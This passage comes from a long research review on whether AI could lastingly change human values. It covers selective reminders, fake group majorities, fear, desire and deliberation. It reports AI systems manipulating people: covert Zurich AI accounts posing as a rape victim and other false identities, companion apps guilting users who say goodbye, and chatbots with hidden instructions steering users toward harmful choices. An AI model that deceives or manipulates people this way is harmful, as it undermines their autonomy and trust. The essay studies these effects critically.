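All these experiments made a brief or limited change and left the rest of the person's life alone. Strandberg's participants went home to the same friends, newspapers and habits that had helped form their original opinions, which may be why their new opinions faded. A superintelligence that ran someone's feeds and also kept their photographs, messages and notes could make them all consistent. It could repeat its attempts at influence for years and learn which had lasting effects. An assistant that remembers its users' conversations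 already has part of this power, because people will ask it what they said last time.

A superintelligent system might not need to falsify anything to manipulate a person's values. An assistant could keep showing someone real photographs of their holidays in the city and seldom show those of their walks in the forest. There would be no forgery to expose. But no experiment has tested whether years of selective reminders would change what someone values.

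False records would be riskier. If people had an independent 50 per cent chance of correcting each altered record, the chance of ten alterations all getting through would be about one in a thousand. People may correct a record without suspecting tampering, though. In Hall's experiment, those who spotted a reversed statement almost always assumed they had misread it or marked the wrong end of the scale. People might believe that once or twice, but a long run of mistakes in the same direction would be harder to explain. Other people's memories could also expose a false record. The resident's brother would know that they had built dens in those woods, unless the AI had altered his records too.

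It is also unclear how much of a value depends on remembered opinions. The resident might accept a record showing that they had once favoured the development and still feel sick at the sight of felled oaks. Hall and colleagues offer some evidence against relying on such feelings. They argue that if people had a strong gut reaction to moral claims, the reversed statements should have felt wrong, but for many participants they didn't. However, reading a statement on a clipboard is a weaker test of gut reactions than standing in a cleared forest.

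It is well established that attention and suggestion can sway close choices, feelings towards political opponents and some memories. The idea that a system could combine many such influences to lastingly change the values people care about most is conjecture. The gaze experiments count against it, since the effect disappeared when people already had a clear preference. The choice blindness experiments count somewhat in its favour, because even some firm opinions changed, at least for a few minutes.

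The difference between swaying a person's choices and changing their values might matter less if an AI permanently controlled their feeds and records. If the system could sway their choices every day, it would achieve most of its goals even if their values stayed the same. However, the person could still recover if the control ever ended.

### A study that could settle it

The deciding experiment could follow the plan of the year-long chatbot trial that would test the resistance view, with Schwartz's questionnaire repeated a year after the influence stopped. But it would change what people notice or recall instead of what a chatbot argues. Volunteers would agree in advance that researchers might alter their feeds or photo reminders, without knowing how. One group's feeds would show more about nature. Another group's feeds would stay the same, but a photo app would remind people more often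 of days they had spent outdoors. Comparison groups would get the same treatment with a different subject, such as careers. Using only true reminders would avoid the ethical problem of planting false memories.

Besides answering the questionnaire, everyone would make real choices unrelated to the material they had seen, such as how to divide money between charities. Someone who had merely seen a lot about forests might give more to a forest charity, while someone who cared more about nature should also give more to protect rivers or seabirds.

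To deal with the problem that Gauthier's results raise, the researchers would restore half the participants' lists of followed accounts to their original state when the changes ended. If new priorities lasted only among people who kept following the new accounts, the feed would be maintaining those priorities, but if they lasted equally well after the reset, the people themselves would have changed.

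Such a study would need roughly 17,000 people in each group to reliably detect an effect as small as the one Stray and colleagues found, about 0.03 standard deviations. It could use fewer if the researchers adjusted for each person's earlier answers. Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would take about 1,600 people per group. A social media company could easily recruit that many people, but a university would struggle to keep them for two years.

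## Group membership

People usually share their values with those around them. The resident who wants to save the forest might belong to a birdwatching club whose members all assume that nature matters. If those friends moved away and the resident befriended people who admired money and big houses, the resident's priorities might change without anyone winning an argument. The dispute is over whether an AI could provide the kind of company that changes people's convictions.

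### How groups affect what people value

It takes very little to make people favour a group. In 1971 the psychologist Henri Tajfel and colleagues sorted British schoolboys into two groups, supposedly by their taste in abstract paintings but in fact at random. The boys didn't know who else was in their group, and their choices couldn't earn them anything. Yet when they divided small sums of money between other boys, they favoured their own group, and often gave it less if that put it further ahead of the other. An app could quickly create groups like these. But the boys took sides without adopting any new principle, so the experiment doesn't show whether such loyalty changes values.

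Loyalty to a group affects how people apply their values. In *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen asked liberal and conservative American students about either a generous or a strict welfare proposal. Without party labels, liberals preferred the generous version and conservatives the strict one. When Cohen told them which party supported the proposal, they followed their own party almost regardless of the content. They denied that the party had influenced them, though they thought it would influence other people.

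Cohen found that the label changed what students thought the policy was and what it meant morally. A liberal could support a harsh policy and still believe it was compassionate. If the resident's birdwatching club endorsed the development, the resident might come to see it as good for nature, without caring any more or less about nature. But the political scientist John Bullock found in 2011 that when Americans received plenty of detail about a policy, the detail influenced them at least as much as the party label.

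In the early 1960s, the sociologists John Lofland and Rodney Stark studied a deeper change, religious conversion, by observing the first American followers of the Unification Church, whose London workshops later won over few visitors. *Becoming a World-Saver* (1965) reported that converts had usually formed close ties with members and had few strong ties outside the group, or let them lapse. Some accepted the doctrine only after making friends in the group. The sample was tiny, and Lofland and Stark thought converts also tended to be unhappy and already looking for a religious answer. Even so, the finding suggests that an AI trying to change someone's convictions would need to become close to that person or influence people who are.

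### Posing as a member

Zurich researchers secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView to test whether AI could pass as an ordinary member of a real community. Members award a "delta" to any reply that makes them reconsider an opinion they have posted. The researchers' anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes four months of replies to 1,061 posts, each randomly assigned to one of three kinds of AI account.

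| Who replied | What the AI had to work with | Replies that earned a delta |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | The post, plus the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, as guessed by another AI | 18% |
| Generic AI | The post alone | 17% |
| AI in the community's style | The post, after training on past replies that had earned deltas | 9% |
| Human members | | 3% |

The AI that imitated the community was the least persuasive, which counts against the idea that sounding like a member is what persuades people. However, the imitation used one specially trained model while the other accounts used a mixture of three, so the result may partly reflect the difference in models.

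The gap between AI and people is also less impressive than it looks. Human members chose which posts to answer and often replied in passing, while each AI reply was the best of 16 drafts. The researchers also discarded more than half of the posts because they were later deleted. A delta records only that a person publicly reconsidered something, on a forum that exists for that purpose, and nobody checked whether the new opinions lasted.

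The accounts often claimed false identities. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to label the 1,532 AI comments that the forum's moderators later released. About 43 per cent claimed an identity in the first person, such as a profession, an ethnicity or an experience of trauma, and 65 per cent appealed to personal experience. Neither work compares the success of these comments with that of the rest, so the experiment doesn't show that pretending to belong persuaded anyone.

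The experiment had serious ethical faults. The researchers did not ask forum members for consent, profiled some of them from their posting histories, and broke the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts' personas included a rape victim and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules.

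Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that a university ethics committee had called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to inform participants as much as possible and follow Reddit's rules. The university says the lead researcher had left before the experiment began, but it still issued a formal warning. The researchers apologised and, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, promised not to publish the results or use the data again, which makes the findings hard to check.

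It is also unclear how well the accounts avoided detection. The draft reports that forum users never suspected AI. But a platform can see patterns across accounts that users can't, and Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* notes that Reddit itself removed 21 of the 34 accounts.

### Creating a false majority

An AI with many accounts could also mislead the resident about what everyone else thinks. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people compared the lengths of lines after hearing several others give the same wrong answer. They went along with the others in 37 per cent of trials, according to *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026). People conform more when the majority seems to belong to their own group. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), a study of conformity among language models, cites a 1990 experiment by Dominic Abrams and colleagues in which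 an in-group majority raised people's conformity from 32 to 58 per cent.

People follow a majority partly because it may know something they don't, and partly because disagreeing is unpleasant. AI systems seem able to influence people in at least the first way. Tsuchiya and Baba had 348 people in Japan make predictions, such as whether a stranger earned more than $50,000, and then showed them advice from one, three or five AI advisers. Whether the advisers agreed mattered much more than how many there were. In the income task with three advisers, people switched to the majority's answer 84 per cent of the time when the advisers were unanimous and 44 per cent when one dissented. People who had started with the right answer kept it only 21 per cent of the time when the advisers unanimously gave the wrong one, compared with 60 per cent when the advisers were split.

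Values can't be checked for correctness the way answers to those questions can. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that comes closer to testing influence on values. In it, 93 people discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five chatbots. All versions used the same arguments, so only the number of speakers differed. When the chatbots disagreed with them, people who talked to three moved about half a point towards the chatbots' view on a six-point scale, while people who talked to one moved slightly away. Five chatbots produced no greater shift than three, and some people reacted against them. On one of the two topics, the number of chatbots made no detectable difference.

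People can agree aloud without being convinced. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave 165 people in Russia moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Some answered on a video call with six actors who all gave the same unpopular answer. Others heard recordings, presented as an AI, that gave an answer either without explanation or with a sentence or two of moral reasoning. Everyone in these groups said their answer aloud and then wrote it down privately.

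In the human group, 56 per cent of spoken answers differed from the written ones. With the AI, the figure was below 3 per cent, whether or not it gave reasons. Venerina and colleagues conclude that the AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the human majority did, and that its influence was more sincere. The first claim is shaky because their measure of conformity, as they describe it, seems to be backwards. It counts answers closer to those of an uninfluenced control group as more conformist. The gap between spoken and written answers doesn't depend on that measure, and it suggests that much of a crowd's influence on moral judgments affects only what people will admit to.

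Even so, public agreement can spread. If the resident's neighbours all hide their concern for the forest because they think they are alone, each will see more evidence that nobody cares. Children and newcomers who learn local values from what people say in public may then adopt a norm that hardly anyone held. An AI could start this process by faking only the first few public statements.

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha et al., *Science*, 2026) considers how this could work on a large scale. It defines a swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, coordinate towards shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's responses, and work across platforms with little human supervision. Such agents could join separate communities and make the same opinion appear popular in all of them. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that,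 over a long period, the agents could alter a community's language, symbols and identity.

Schroeder and colleagues make an argument about what swarms could do, without an experiment, and say the harms depend on how platforms and governments respond. In their own historical example, Russia's 2016 influence campaign on Twitter had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content. They reply that human staff limited how much that campaign could post and how fast it could learn, and that AI removes those limits. It does, but a swarm would still have to get into the communities that people care about, where members may know each other offline.

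### Would people discount an artificial crowd?

If people know that a crowd may be artificial, they have good reason to ignore it. Suppose someone starts undecided between two answers and hears n independent people favour one of them, each with a probability p of being right. The odds that the favoured answer is correct are then

odds = (p / (1 − p))ⁿ

If each commenter is right with probability p = 0.6, one comment gives odds of 1.5 to 1, or 60 per cent. Five independent comments give about 7.6 to 1, or 88 per cent. But if one AI writes all five, they provide only as much evidence as one comment, so the probability stays at 60 per cent, and if the AI is lying, they provide no evidence.

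Some evidence suggests that people discount machines. One participant in the Russian study said, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me." Experiments with robots give mixed results. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes three robot versions of Asch's test. One found no significant conformity, another found significant conformity, and in the third, children conformed but adults tended to resist.

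However, participants in the experiments by Song and colleagues and by Tsuchiya and Baba knew they were dealing with AI, and agreement among the AIs still affected them. Some of Song's participants said they wanted to fit in with the chatbots. Labeling a crowd as AI therefore weakens its influence less reliably than the objection assumes. Neither team included a matching human crowd, so it is unknown whether the label weakened the influence at all in these experiments.

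People online usually face a harder problem than a labelled crowd, since any account might be a person or a machine. They can mistakenly trust fake neighbours or dismiss real ones. Schroeder and colleagues expect some people to retreat into private groups and others to accuse genuine users of being bots. Dismissing real neighbours could also help a manipulator. If the resident decided that the other people defending the forest were probably software, the resident would lose their support.

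An experiment could measure the discount directly. Researchers would put volunteers into online discussion groups for several months, where the other members favoured one value, such as wealth over nature. All the groups would receive the same messages, but some volunteers would believe the members were human, some would know they were AI, and some would know only that an unspecified share might be. The discount is then

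discount = 1 − (shift with the warning / shift without it)

If priorities shifted by 0.20 standard deviations without a warning and by 0.05 with one, the discount would be 75 per cent. A discount near 100 per cent would support the objection, and one near zero would refute it.

Volunteers would have to answer Schwartz's questionnaire privately, because people's spoken and written answers differed so much in Russia. The researchers would also need to repeat the questionnaire months later, because people sometimes remember a message after they have forgotten why they distrusted its source. Further groups of real people, with and without a warning about bots, would show whether the warning also made volunteers dismiss genuine opinion.

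### A group with an AI at its centre

An AI might bring real people together instead of surrounding a user with fake companions. It could introduce lonely users to others with similar interests, host their conversations and become the thing they had in common. Because the friendships would be real, members would have no reason to discount the group as artificial. Lofland and Stark's account suggests that this would be the most powerful group method, because it gives people close ties inside the group.

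People have already formed communities around chatbots, though the reports vary in quality. The best documented case came in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o. Attached users protested together online, and the company restored the model for paying customers within days. OpenAI's reversal confirms that the protest worked, but it doesn't show that the model had changed anyone's values, since many of the protesters may simply have wanted a product they liked.

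Researchers at MIT led by Pat Pataranutaporn analysed 1,506 of the most popular posts on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum for people with AI partners that had more than 27,000 members in 2025. The forum's main topics are therefore well established, but popular posts are a poor guide to ordinary members, and the researchers had no record of what members valued before they joined.

The reports most relevant to conversion provide the weakest evidence. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, Adele Lopez described people gathering around chatbot personas that wrote mystically about spirals and awakening. Some users posted texts that could bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots, and set up online communities for them. Lopez relied mainly on public posts, and it is hard to tell whether these express sincere belief or role-play, and whether a user or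 a chatbot wrote them. The essay is good evidence that such posts exist, but it doesn't reliably show how many people changed their convictions.

All these groups could also have attracted people who already thought differently from most. To separate recruitment from conversion, researchers would have to follow newcomers from their first visit, including those who soon left, and record their values and friendships. If Lofland and Stark were right, values would change most in people who made friends in the group and lost touch with people outside it.

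A group of real people would be harder for an AI to control than a group of accounts it ran itself, since members could talk privately, quarrel or leave. But members who used the AI might carry its influence into their private conversations. In an experiment with 83 people, *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) found that talking to an opinionated chatbot affected people's opinions and how they then discussed the topic with each other. A person who never used the AI could still hear its views from a friend who did.

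## Fear and desire

Groups usually change people over months or years, but a frightening message or a tempting offer can change what someone does within minutes. The resident who wants to save the forest might agree to a wide firebreak the same afternoon they heard that nearby woodland had caught fire twice that summer. Few people doubt that an AI could stir up such feelings, but people disagree about whether the feelings last long enough, or have enough lasting effect, to change what a person values.

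### What frightening messages achieve

Much of the evidence on fear comes from health campaigns. A fear appeal is a message that describes a danger and recommends a way to avoid it. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) pooled experiments on 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. Compared with a milder message or none, fear appeals shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations in the recommended direction.

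That effect is small, considering how much the messages frightened people. In the 71 samples where researchers measured fear, the messages raised it by one standard deviation. Very frightening messages worked no better than moderately frightening ones, so an AI might gain little by terrifying people.

The effect doesn't obviously fade. In studies that measured it more than two weeks later, it averaged 0.35 for messages that mentioned death and 0.46 for those that didn't, at least as large as on the same day. But these averages come from only 27 samples, and the comparison is between different studies rather than the same people over time. For delays of one to 14 days, the averages were 0.79 for messages that mentioned death and 0.02 for those that didn't, so such comparisons are rough.

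Fear appeals were about twice as effective when they recommended a one-time action, such as getting vaccinated, as when they recommended a habit, such as exercise. Someone who books a vaccination only has to stay worried until the appointment. Living by a value is more like keeping up a habit, so fear may be less effective at changing values than at prompting a single action.

Even fear's effect on single actions is uncertain. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the articles measured whether people got vaccinated, and in that one, fear made no difference. Fear can also backfire. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause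 autism. However, Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear reliably backfired.

A fear appeal can succeed without changing a person's values. A smoker who quits after seeing a photograph of a diseased lung already wanted to live. The resident who accepts the firebreak may still care about nature as much as before, but also care about the neighbours' houses.

### Reminders of death

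According to terror management theory, fear also affects values directly, because people who are reminded of their own death cling more tightly to their culture's beliefs and values. In a 1994 American experiment, participants who had reflected on their death more strongly preferred the writer of a pro-American essay to the writer of an anti-American one. A 2010 meta-analysis of such studies put the average effect at 0.82 standard deviations. If that estimate were right, an AI could strengthen people's patriotism just by reminding them of death.

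The effect has not replicated well. Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff led Many Labs 4, in which 21 American laboratories repeated the 1994 experiment with more than 2,200 people. About half the laboratories followed a procedure that experts on the theory helped design, and the rest designed their own. Neither group found the effect, and the overall effect size was 0.07, too small to distinguish from zero. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two more failed replications, with 101 Norwegians and 784 Americans.

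Reminders of death make people think about death. Rife (2025) reports a study by 22 laboratories in 11 countries, with 3,447 people, that confirmed this and found the effect was stronger without a delay. But it is doubtful whether these thoughts strengthen people's cultural values.

Defenders of the theory can object to the timing of Many Labs 4, which ran from September 2016 to May 2017. One of the original researchers said they would not have run the study around Donald Trump's election. Klein and colleagues accept that the effect might appear only in certain political climates or after a catastrophe. But an influence that works only in rare conditions would be a poor tool for changing a population's values.

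### Threat and intolerance

In *The Authoritarian Dynamic* (2005), the political scientist Karen Stenner offers a more persuasive account of what fear does. She argues that some people have a lasting predisposition to prefer sameness and obedience to diversity and freedom. Researchers can measure it without mentioning politics, by asking whether it matters more for children to be well-mannered or curious. In calm times, people with this predisposition may seem about as tolerant as everyone else. They become much less tolerant when they think society no longer shares common values or its leaders have failed. Personal misfortunes, such as losing a job, don't have this effect.

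On this account, threat brings out a disposition that people already have. Stenner also found that people with the opposite disposition became more tolerant under the same kind of threat. An AI that spread alarm about social division would therefore polarise a society rather than make all of it intolerant, though intolerant people might still gain enough support to take power.

Other researchers disagree about who changes under threat. In 2011 the political scientists Marc Hetherington and Elizabeth Suhay found that when Americans low in authoritarianism felt threatened by terrorism, they moved towards the views of authoritarians on the "war on terror". People who already held those views had less room to change. If Hetherington and Suhay are right, fear can win support for authoritarian policies even from people with no prior leaning towards authoritarianism. Both accounts may be true of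 different threats, because a bomb endangers everyone while disagreement bothers only some people.

The Covid-19 pandemic provided a more direct test of whether fear changes values. Ella Daniel and colleagues had been tracking Schwartz's values among Australian adults since 2017, and the averages had stayed stable. Early in the pandemic, conservation values such as security became more important and openness to change became less important, especially among people who worried about their health. By late 2020 this shift had partly reversed.

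A serious threat can shift a population's value priorities, but they tend to drift back as the threat eases. The pandemic also changed daily life through lockdowns and isolation, so fear may have caused only part of the shift. A superintelligence that controlled the news might keep people frightened for years. Their new priorities could then last as long as the fear did, but the system would have to keep producing believable threats.

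### Wanting and liking

People often come to value what they enjoy, but they can want something without enjoying it, so desire may not be a better route to their values than fear. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, the neuroscientist Kent Berridge recalls that most researchers in the 1980s believed that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced pleasure.

Berridge's team judged a rat's pleasure by its face, because rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine would starve beside a full bowl, but still licked their lips when researchers put sugar in their mouths. They had stopped wanting food but still liked it. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* describes the reverse case, in which rats with raised dopamine ran more eagerly towards sweet food and ate more of it.

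The same distinction appears in people. According to *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, blocking dopamine reduced people's desire for more food, cocaine or heroin without reducing how much they said they liked it.

Berridge and Terry Robinson used the distinction to explain addiction. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, they point out that repeated drug use makes the dopamine system more sensitive. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* notes that addicts may want a drug intensely long after it has stopped giving them pleasure, and even when they recognise the harm it does. If dopamine produced pleasure, they would instead enjoy each dose more and could make do with less.

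### Desires altered by drugs and electrodes

Doctors have given people new desires by accident. Parkinson's disease kills cells that make dopamine, and many patients take drugs called dopamine agonists, which mimic dopamine. In 2010 Daniel Weintraub and colleagues reported that, of 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada, 5.0 per cent had a gambling problem, while others shopped, binged on food or pursued sex compulsively. At least one of these four problems affected 17.1 per cent of patients on dopamine agonists, compared with 6.9 per cent of patients not taking them.

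Weintraub and colleagues did not assign the drugs at random, but the compulsions often fade when doctors reduce the dose or stop the drug, which suggests that the drug causes them. Still, more than four in five patients on these drugs had no such compulsions, so even acting directly on the brain's chemistry did not give most people powerful new urges.

This kind of wanting need not be conscious or pleasant, as *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* explains. A patient may gamble away their savings while still thinking gambling is foolish.

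Brain stimulation can also change what people enjoy. In 2014 Mariska Mantione and colleagues described a Dutch man they had treated for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder with deep brain stimulation, which sends small currents to part of the brain through implanted electrodes. Some months later he heard a Johnny Cash song on the radio. He had never cared much for Cash, but now he bought the albums and listened to little else. Whenever the stimulator's batteries ran down, he went back to his old favourites, including the Rolling Stones.

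This is a single case, and a taste in music is far narrower than a value. It does show that a person can acquire a desire that they are happy with but have no reasons for. But like the urge to gamble, the new taste seems to have depended on its physical cause, because it disappeared when the current stopped.

### A month with a friendly chatbot

A chatbot would have to produce lasting desires through conversation, since it can't stimulate the brain with electrodes. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), a study by AISI and the University of Oxford, provides the best evidence on whether it can. The researchers recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly gave each person one of five versions of the same Llama model, from cold and formal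 to very warm. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed an interest in the user. The researchers controlled the warmth by adjusting the model's internal activity instead of giving it written instructions, so users couldn't easily get it to change its manner.

After the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was only 4 points. Slightly more than half of this change came from people growing to like the cold versions, and the rest came from the warm versions' rating falling by about three points.

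Attachment, by contrast, increased. Each Friday, participants rated how much they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over. Agreement was about 6 points higher with the warm versions. It rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the warmer ones. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so some of it may have been ordinary sadness about a routine ending.

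By the end, people who had used the warm versions were also about 6 points more likely than users of the cold ones to say they would seek AI companionship in the future. A single session had no such effect a month later. Yet participants felt less understood by the AI as the weeks went on, and the warm versions did not detectably improve their emotional or social health.

Kirk and colleagues compare this pattern to the separation of wanting from liking. They estimate that 23 per cent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Chance would put some people in that group, so comparing versions of the AI is more informative. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one extra person showed the pattern. When the conversations were also about emotional subjects, the figure was one in 11.

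In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about AISI's research, Gausen (2025) describes such patterns as addiction-like. Kirk and colleagues are more cautious, noting that larger doses usually deepen an addiction, whereas here moderately warm versions produced the strongest attachment and the warmest put people off. The warm versions also caused no measurable harm to wellbeing.

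The study did not measure Schwartz's values, and it ended when participants' access to the chatbot did. It found that people who used the warm versions saw the AI as more like a friend, by 14 points, and were about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI is conscious. Someone who believes this might start to worry about the welfare of chatbots. That would extend their concern for others to chatbots, without necessarily making that concern a higher priority.

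### Keeping users from leaving

Some companion apps try to influence users who are saying goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model pose as users and say goodbye 200 times on each of six popular apps. Across five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of the replies were emotionally manipulative, with rates ranging from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. Some of these replies tried to make the user feel guilty, some hinted at something the user would miss, and a few ignored the goodbye. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies.

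The audit doesn't show whether anyone designed the replies. A company that earns more when people stay longer has a motive to write them, but a model could also learn them from romantic fiction or from training that rewards long conversations. Learning them that way would fit the side-effect view.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested the replies on 1,161 American adults, who talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

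| Reply to the goodbye | Average time people stayed, in seconds | Intention to give up the app, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 43 |
| Role-plays grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 74 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 55 | 60 |
| Objects that the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 48 |
| Claims to need the user | 42 | 70 |

(The neutral reply had slightly different wording in the two experiments.)

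The hint kept people on the app longest and did not make them more inclined to leave it for good. Competition between companies would therefore do little to remove it, although it might discourage the clingier replies.

Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, and anger led some people to write back to the more aggressive replies. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed, though guilt might matter more to someone who had used a companion for a year. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in about three-quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to go. The replies delayed people for a minute or so but did not change their minds about leaving.

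### Steered choices

An AI can also steer people by advising them badly. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people three fictional problems each. Some people considered purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and others emotional difficulties, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI for at least ten turns and rated them again. Some of the AIs tried to help, while others had secret instructions to steer people towards a particular harmful option.

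On the emotional problems, people switched to a harmful option in about 42 per cent of cases with a manipulative AI and 13 per cent with a neutral one. On the purchases, they switched in about 60 per cent of cases with a manipulative AI. The figure for the neutral AI is 28 per cent in the paper's results but 36 per cent in its abstract, so the size of that gap is less certain. Giving the AI a list of psychological tactics made little difference to how many people switched. At least three-quarters of the people who talked to a manipulative AI still called it helpful.

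These effects are large, but the changes in purchase choices reflect false beliefs about which product would meet the imaginary user's needs and budget rather than new priorities. Participants also had nothing at stake, and Sabour and colleagues didn't check whether the new preferences lasted.

### Craving and valuing

A person who craves something feels drawn to it, but a person who values it also thinks it is worth pursuing and would be sorry to stop caring about it. People often value what they crave, but many smokers don't. In 2004 Geoffrey Fong and colleagues reported a survey of smokers in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. About nine in ten said they wouldn't start smoking if they had their lives over again. Many of them had wanted cigarettes every day for decades without coming to endorse the habit.

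Something similar happens with phones. The economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song offered Americans a tool that let them limit their future screen time, and people used it to cut back substantially. The economists estimated in 2022 that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of the time people spend on social media. So a system that hooks people on an activity has not necessarily made them value it.

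But smoking may be a misleadingly reassuring example. Smokers know that cigarettes kill, and decades of public health campaigns have encouraged them to regret the habit. Users of a pleasant, cheap and respectable companion would have much less reason to object to their desire for it.

Several conditions could help such a desire turn into a value. Enjoyment is one, because people find it easier to defend something that still gives them pleasure. People also tend to infer their attitudes from their behaviour, which may explain Strandberg's results. Someone who has spent every evening with an AI for a year may conclude that this kind of company matters to them. Friends who share the habit, such as members of AI-centred communities, could supply reasons for it. And as other interests lapse, the person has less to compare the habit with.

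Suppose the resident starts spending weekends talking to an AI companion instead of going birdwatching. If they keep thinking "I really should get out more", the change is a craving or a habit. Their values would have changed if they came to think time outdoors was wasted, encouraged their children to stay in, and stopped supporting the nature reserve.

Researchers could look for this change by extending the AISI study to a year or more. Every few months, they would ask participants who weren't using the AI at the time whether they would accept a free tool to limit their use, and whether they would give up their desire for the AI if they could. People who crave the AI without endorsing that desire should often say yes. If fewer people said yes over time while use stayed high, participants might be coming to endorse their desire.

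They might also refuse because the AI had become more useful or more fun, so the researchers would again need Schwartz's questionnaire and choices unrelated to AI. The researchers would then withdraw the AI for several months. A craving should weaken, or people should at least still wish to be rid of it, but people who had come to value AI companionship would still defend it.

The same approach would work for fear. Once a threat had clearly passed, people who had only been frightened should be glad to relax, while those whose values had changed would still put security first and think everyone else should too.

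## Deliberation

A person who acts out of fear or desire can still reconsider. The resident who agreed to a firebreak after two fires nearby might, a month later, weigh the forest against the safety of the neighbours' houses. Many people now do some of this deliberating with a chatbot. People disagree about whether reasoning with an AI changes their values or only the opinions they reach by applying them.

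An AI could capture the resident's deliberation without lying, by choosing the considerations, supplying the words or taking over the judgment. It could choose the considerations by repeatedly raising fire risk and house prices but never mentioning the owls. It would supply the words if it drafted the resident's letter to the council and the resident kept describing the forest in the AI's phrases. It would take over the judgment if the resident simply asked it what to do and did it.

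### A chatbot that pushed moral ratings up and down

The boldest claim that talking to an AI changes values comes from a small experiment in Hong Kong, which Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They showed 53 young adults eight short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly or a teacher hitting a sleeping student's hand with a ruler. Participants rated how immoral each was from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely) and said how much punishment the person deserved. They then talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the same behaviour again.

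In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the behaviour with the participant and had hidden instructions to change the participant's rating. It did this mainly by choosing which considerations to raise. To make people more lenient, it asked about motives, pressure and whether the harm could be undone. To make them stricter, it asked about foreseeable harm, the duties of the person's role and who else was affected. In the other four rounds, a chatbot talked about something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight cases again.

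| Rounds | Average rating before | Right after the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot pushed for a stricter rating (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot pushed for a more lenient rating (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Unrelated chat (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

Teng and colleagues conclude that brief chats can change core moral values for at least two weeks. They also say the effect grew stronger, but the ratings after two weeks did not differ significantly from those right after the chat.

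### Would the ratings have moved anyway?

These figures are hard to interpret because the chatbot pushed people towards the middle of the scale, trying to lower first ratings above 5 and raise those below 5. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle without any help, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. For example, a participant who would usually give the teacher with the ruler a 7 might give an 8 after a bad morning. Two weeks later, they will probably answer 7 again, whether or not a chatbot has tried to persuade them.

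The steady average in the unrelated rounds doesn't rule this out, because those rounds mixed high and low ratings. If the high ones fell and the low ones rose, the average would hardly change.

The same problem affects the index that Teng and colleagues used to combine both directions. For rounds with the persuading chatbot, they calculated

first rating above 5: index = (first − later) / first

first rating below 5: index = (later − first) / first

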